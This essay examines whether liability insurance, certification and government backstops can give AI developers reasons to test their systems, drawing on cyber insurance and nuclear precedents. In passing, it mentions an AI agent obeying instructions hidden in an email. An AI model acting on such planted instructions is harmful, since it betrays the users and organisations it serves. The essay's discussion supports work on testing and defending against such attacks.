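An insurer that required only the basic controls could truthfully say that they cut its clients' risk by a seventh, but a client would still be more likely to have a breach than if it had never bought insurance.

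Insurance can make companies more careful only if they were taking too little care to begin with. Trout expects the most improvement where a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, where competitors are pressing it to hurry, or where its managers ignore rare disasters. Insurers can improve care less when products often cause small accidents, because unhappy customers already punish the seller.

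According to Trout, insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance for rare disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced the harm. The evidence on car insurance is mixed. One study found strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers, but in another, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer.

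Liability insurers can also save money by making it harder for victims to win compensation, which doesn't prevent any harm. Trout accepts the sceptics' complaint that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers have sometimes withheld investigators' findings from the company that was attacked, making another breach more likely. Trout proposes compulsory disclosure and, for catastrophes, liability without proof of negligence. If a developer must pay however careful it was, its insurer has more to gain from preventing accidents than from contesting claims.

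### What cyber insurance shows

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the cyber insurance market. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), the hope behind it was that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, give discounts to companies that used them, and update their advice every year, much faster than Congress could pass a law.

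Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurance mostly did not make companies more careful. Insurers' data were incomplete, and attackers changed their methods. Insurers relied on questionnaires instead of technical inspections, and most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. If a company's premium does not depend on what it spends on security, testing does not lower that premium. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same result from AI insurance, because AI systems are even harder to assess.

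Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses, and they have agreed to require some controls, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors computers for intruders. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard, although governments and software companies were promoting it too. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25%, which suggests that security does affect some premiums.

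CSIS says the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' controls. Insurers seem to have spread a few precautions that are easy to name and fairly easy to check. An outside scan can detect an out-of-date server, but not whether an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in an email.

Loss ratios are a poor guide to whether insurers made their clients safer. An insurer's loss ratio is its claims and related costs as a share of the premiums it collects, and a typical target is between 40% and 60%. Trout reports that American cyber insurers had a ratio of 32.4% in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack that year caused about $3 billion of insured losses. Among the insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies, only about 5% had ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017. Even the worst-hit insurers rarely had ratios above about 130%, and they usually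 recovered within a year or two.

These figures show that cyber insurance was profitable. A low ratio of claims to premiums can come from safer clients, but also from high prices, many exclusions or a year without a very large claim. If an insurer collects $1 million in premiums and pays $400,000 in claims, its ratio is 40%. If it halves its prices and its clients suffer the same attacks, the ratio is 80%. The insurers with the lowest ratios therefore didn't necessarily prevent more attacks than those with the highest.

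The two sides also disagree about the jump in losses around 2020. Schwarcz and Wolff treat the surge in ransomware as proof that insurers did not understand the risk they were pricing. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent staff home to work on poorly protected systems, and notes that loss ratios later returned to their earlier level. Either way, insurers failed to foresee a change in how criminals would attack their clients, and AI could bring more such changes.

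Comparing insured companies with uninsured ones is more direct but can be just as misleading, because careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance. Suppose that half of 1,000 companies are careful and have a 2% yearly chance of a breach, while the careless half have an 8% chance. If 80% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones buy insurance, 3.2% of insured companies will have a breach in a year, compared with 6.8% of uninsured ones. Insurance appears to roughly halve the risk, even though it changed no company's behaviour in this example. Insurers that turn away careless applicants would widen the gap. The comparison could also make insurance look less effective than it is if companies that expect an attack are the most eager to buy it.

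The study of monitored drivers partly avoids this problem. Drivers who accepted monitoring were already safer than average, a selection effect, but they then became even safer. A similar study of AI insurance could follow the same companies before and after their insurer began to require red teaming. Better still, an insurer could offer free tests to a random half of its clients and compare later claims between the two groups.

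### The precedent of Underwriters Laboratories

American insurers have backed product testing successfully before. Electric lighting and wiring brought new fire hazards, and in 1894 insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with them. Manufacturers submitted products, the laboratory tested them against a standard, and those that passed could carry its label. Insurers, building inspectors and shoppers could then recognise a safer product without testing it themselves.

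Fire insurers had a good reason to pay for the laboratory's work, since they had more to gain from it than any manufacturer or homeowner. A safer lamp protected the buyer's house and perhaps the neighbours', while an insurer with policies all over a city saved money on every fire that the work prevented.

The AIUC-1 certificate is an attempt to do something similar for AI agents, but AI differs from electrical goods in several ways:

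- A lamp leaves the factory in the form the laboratory approved. A model provider can change the model behind an agent overnight, and the shop can connect the agent to new data the next day.
- Faulty wiring does not look for a way round the test, but criminals do.
- Fire insurers were already paying for electrical fires. Insurers that exclude AI losses save nothing when a test prevents one.
- Underwriters Laboratories did not sell insurance on the products it approved, whereas AIUC sells both certificates and insurance.

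In one respect AI is easier to test than older technologies. Trout points out that red teams can attack a live AI system quite cheaply, which nobody could do to a nuclear power plant. An AI testing laboratory could rerun its attacks after every update and withdraw its label if the new version failed. It would need access to each new version, and customers would need to be able to check the label online, since a printed one would soon be out of date.

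### When thousands of policyholders use one model

Accumulation risk makes AI especially hard to insure. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year, and more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. If all the losses would come from one flaw in a model the clients share, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The expected cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but only a very large insurer could survive a $1 billion loss in a single year.

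An insurer can normally limit this danger by selling to clients in different places and industries. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that this works badly for cyber risks, because companies everywhere use the same operating systems and cloud services. Cyber insurers responded by capping how much cover they sell and excluding some catastrophes, such as attacks by foreign governments.

In principle, accumulation also gives an insurer a strong reason to pay for testing. If a $500,000 test of the shared model halved the 1% risk, it would save the insurer $5 million a year in expected claims. The same test would save each client only $5,000, so none of them would buy it. An insurer with just 50 of these clients would save $250,000, so it wouldn't buy the test either.

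The incentive disappears if the insurer excludes the loss. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model providers for now, because they consider such losses uninsurable. This protects the insurers, but it leaves thousands of deployers exposed to a flaw they can't fix. It also means that insurers, the only party that would have gained enough to look for the flaw, no longer have a reason to. Only the model provider would then have both the access and the money to do the testing.

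### Developers that could not pay for a disaster

A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages it might owe. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing $50 billion of damage. Better testing would halve that chance. The testing would be worth $250 million a year to everyone affected, but only $50 million to the developer, because it can't lose more than it has. If the testing and the delay to its product cost $100 million, the developer has no financial reason to do the testing.

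Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a developer has no financial reason to care how much worse a disaster gets once the damages exceed its assets and any plausible insurance. The article proposes punitive damages as a remedy. These could help only if courts imposed them for smaller accidents that the developer survived, since a bankrupt company can't pay extra.

How many developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it easily, and most AI start-ups could not. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could have paid it only if investors had put in more money after the accident, but both companies are much larger now. A Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times said the biggest developers could afford many liabilities,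 although a major incident could still overwhelm them.

Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem, although Trout's earlier work and that of the legal scholar Gabriel Weil treated it as the most important one. But the conclusion depends on the $20 billion figure, which measures what insurers can pay rather than how much harm AI could do. By Trout's figures, the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion. A disaster that cost a hundredth as much would come to $160 billion, which is eight times the $20 billion figure and would be much harder for even the largest developers to pay.

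Trout puts more weight on competition. Developers are racing for a very large market, so a company that spends a month testing may permanently lose customers. Its rivals can copy the results of any safety research it pays for. One developer's accident could turn the public against all of them, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident turned people against nuclear power, yet each developer would prefer that the others pay to prevent one. The company that moves fastest may also be the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers could counter some of this pressure because they have no AI system to release and must by law hold money in reserve for rare disasters.

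### What developers buy now

The largest AI companies hold the usual corporate policies, including general liability and cyber insurance, but these are small compared with what the companies could owe. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has at most about $300 million of cover. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, five times that amount, and is paying it from its own funds. Security testing would not have prevented that case, which concerned copyright, but it shows that a single claim can exceed the available insurance.

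George Lewin-Smith, the chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told The Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would pay for billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Existing policies also exclude many of the worst cases. Trout says they almost certainly leave out warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

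Small policies can still lead to some testing. According to The Wall Street Journal, developers buy specialist AI cover partly to reassure regulators and investors, and insurers often run simulations before selling a policy to estimate how likely the system is to make errors. A developer might therefore accept an outside test to get a $50 million policy, even if that policy would make little difference in a disaster.

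Insurance can also discourage a company from reporting what it finds. David Sacks, a member of the White House's new task force on AI, suggested that insurers could help enforce a voluntary agreement on safety controls. If a developer had recorded a safety problem under the agreement, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover the developer's directors. That would give directors a reason to fix known problems, but also to avoid having them recorded.

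### Compulsory insurance, mutuals and government backstops

Insurance depends on liability, because a developer that doesn't expect to owe damages has little reason to insure against them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, argues that insurance alone will probably not make AI companies bear the costs they cause. California's SB 53 does little to strengthen the incentive to insure. As Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, it does not focus on making developers liable for harm, unlike the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed a year earlier.

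If developers are liable, governments could require them to buy insurance, encourage them to insure one another, or promise to pay for the largest losses. The table applies some of these arrangements to the developer with $10 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, assuming that insurance pays first and the developer's own assets second.

| Arrangement | Yearly value to the developer of halving the risk |
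|---|---|
| No insurance | $50 million |
| Compulsory $2 billion policy at a fixed price | $50 million |
| Compulsory $2 billion policy, priced by risk | $60 million |
| Compulsory $20 billion policy, priced by risk | $150 million |
| $2 billion policy priced by risk, and a free government backstop | $10 million |
| $2 billion policy and a government backstop, both priced by risk | $250 million |

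If better testing costs $100 million, only the $20 billion policy and the backstop priced by risk make it worth buying.

Trout recommends requiring only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, for at least $2 billion each, and only against specified catastrophes. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a captive is not independent and would not challenge its parent's decisions. Trout thinks a broader rule that made many companies buy small policies would do little, because insurers would make little effort for each client and would exclude the catastrophes if the law let them.

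In the table, a $2 billion policy adds only $10 million to the value of testing. The policy's main benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions, which the calculation leaves out. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on one client can't wait until claims come in to learn about the risk.

Schwarcz and Wolff object that insurers won't be able to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, so testing won't lower a developer's premium. Trout answers that insurers can refuse to cover a developer that lacks certain protections, even if they can't put a price on those protections. A crude premium based on how widely a developer's models are used would also make rapid expansion more expensive. That might slow the race between developers, but it would not give them more reason to test than to lower the premium in other ways, such as serving fewer customers.

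The limited supply of insurance is another obstacle. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, so $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects few or no offers much above $500 million. If a law required more cover than insurers would sell, it would effectively ban the development of advanced AI.

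Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. If five developers shared each $20 billion loss equally, each would pay $4 billion when a rival caused one. Halving one developer's 1% annual risk of such a loss would save each of the others an expected $20 million a year, so they would have good reason to insist on inspections. Ordinary insurers lack engineers who understand the technology, but the developers could lend the mutual some of theirs.

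American nuclear operators insure some of their risks through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. A pool of ordinary insurers covers other risks and bases its premiums partly on plant inspections. In the 1970s, insurers' prices implied one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government study estimated one per 20,000 years. The later accident record was closer to the insurers' figure. The insurers therefore priced a rare danger well with very little data, although reactors change much more slowly than AI models.

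Competing developers may not form a mutual insurer until after a serious accident. Nuclear operators formed theirs only after Three Mile Island. Members might also vote for lenient inspections, because they will be inspected themselves. If courts judge negligence by industry practice, an insurer that covers the whole industry can save money by keeping standards low. Strict liability would remove that advantage. Trout suggests that governments threaten to set up a compulsory pool of ordinary insurers, with higher premiums, if developers don't organise a mutual themselves.

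CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered scheme, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 for nuclear power, in which the government would cover AI catastrophes too large for private insurers. The main purpose is to keep insurance available. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism, and major building projects stalled because lenders required that cover.

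A free backstop could badly weaken the incentive to test. In the table, it cuts the value of testing from $60 million to $10 million because it also protects the developer's own $10 billion. Trout similarly criticizes America's oil spill fund for collecting the same tax on every barrel however careful the company is. A government could avoid this by charging developers according to their risk, but it would need to measure that risk at least as well as an insurer. Schwarcz and Wolff add that after years of discussion about a backstop for cyber insurance, it is still unclear which losses it would cover or what insurers would have to do in return.

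Investors could take on some of the risk instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers sell catastrophe bonds and pay the buyers regular interest. The buyers' money would be held in a separate fund, which would pay out if a defined AI disaster happened. If investors accepted lower interest from developers with good test results, the bonds would reward testing. But investors don't usually inspect the companies whose risks they buy, so someone else would have to do the tests and publish the results.

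Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require audits, tests and incident reports than wait for insurers to do it. Trout replies that regulators face the same lack of knowledge as insurers, and that public and private rules can support each other, as when insurers developed car safety tests before the government had its own. The two approaches are compatible, since an insurer could use the results of legally required tests.

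Brundage and colleagues also recommend that governments buy from advanced AI developers only if the developers have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. This would not need a new liability law, but the contract would have to set a minimum amount of cover and rule out captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Otherwise a developer could qualify with a policy from its own captive, without any outsider having tested its systems.
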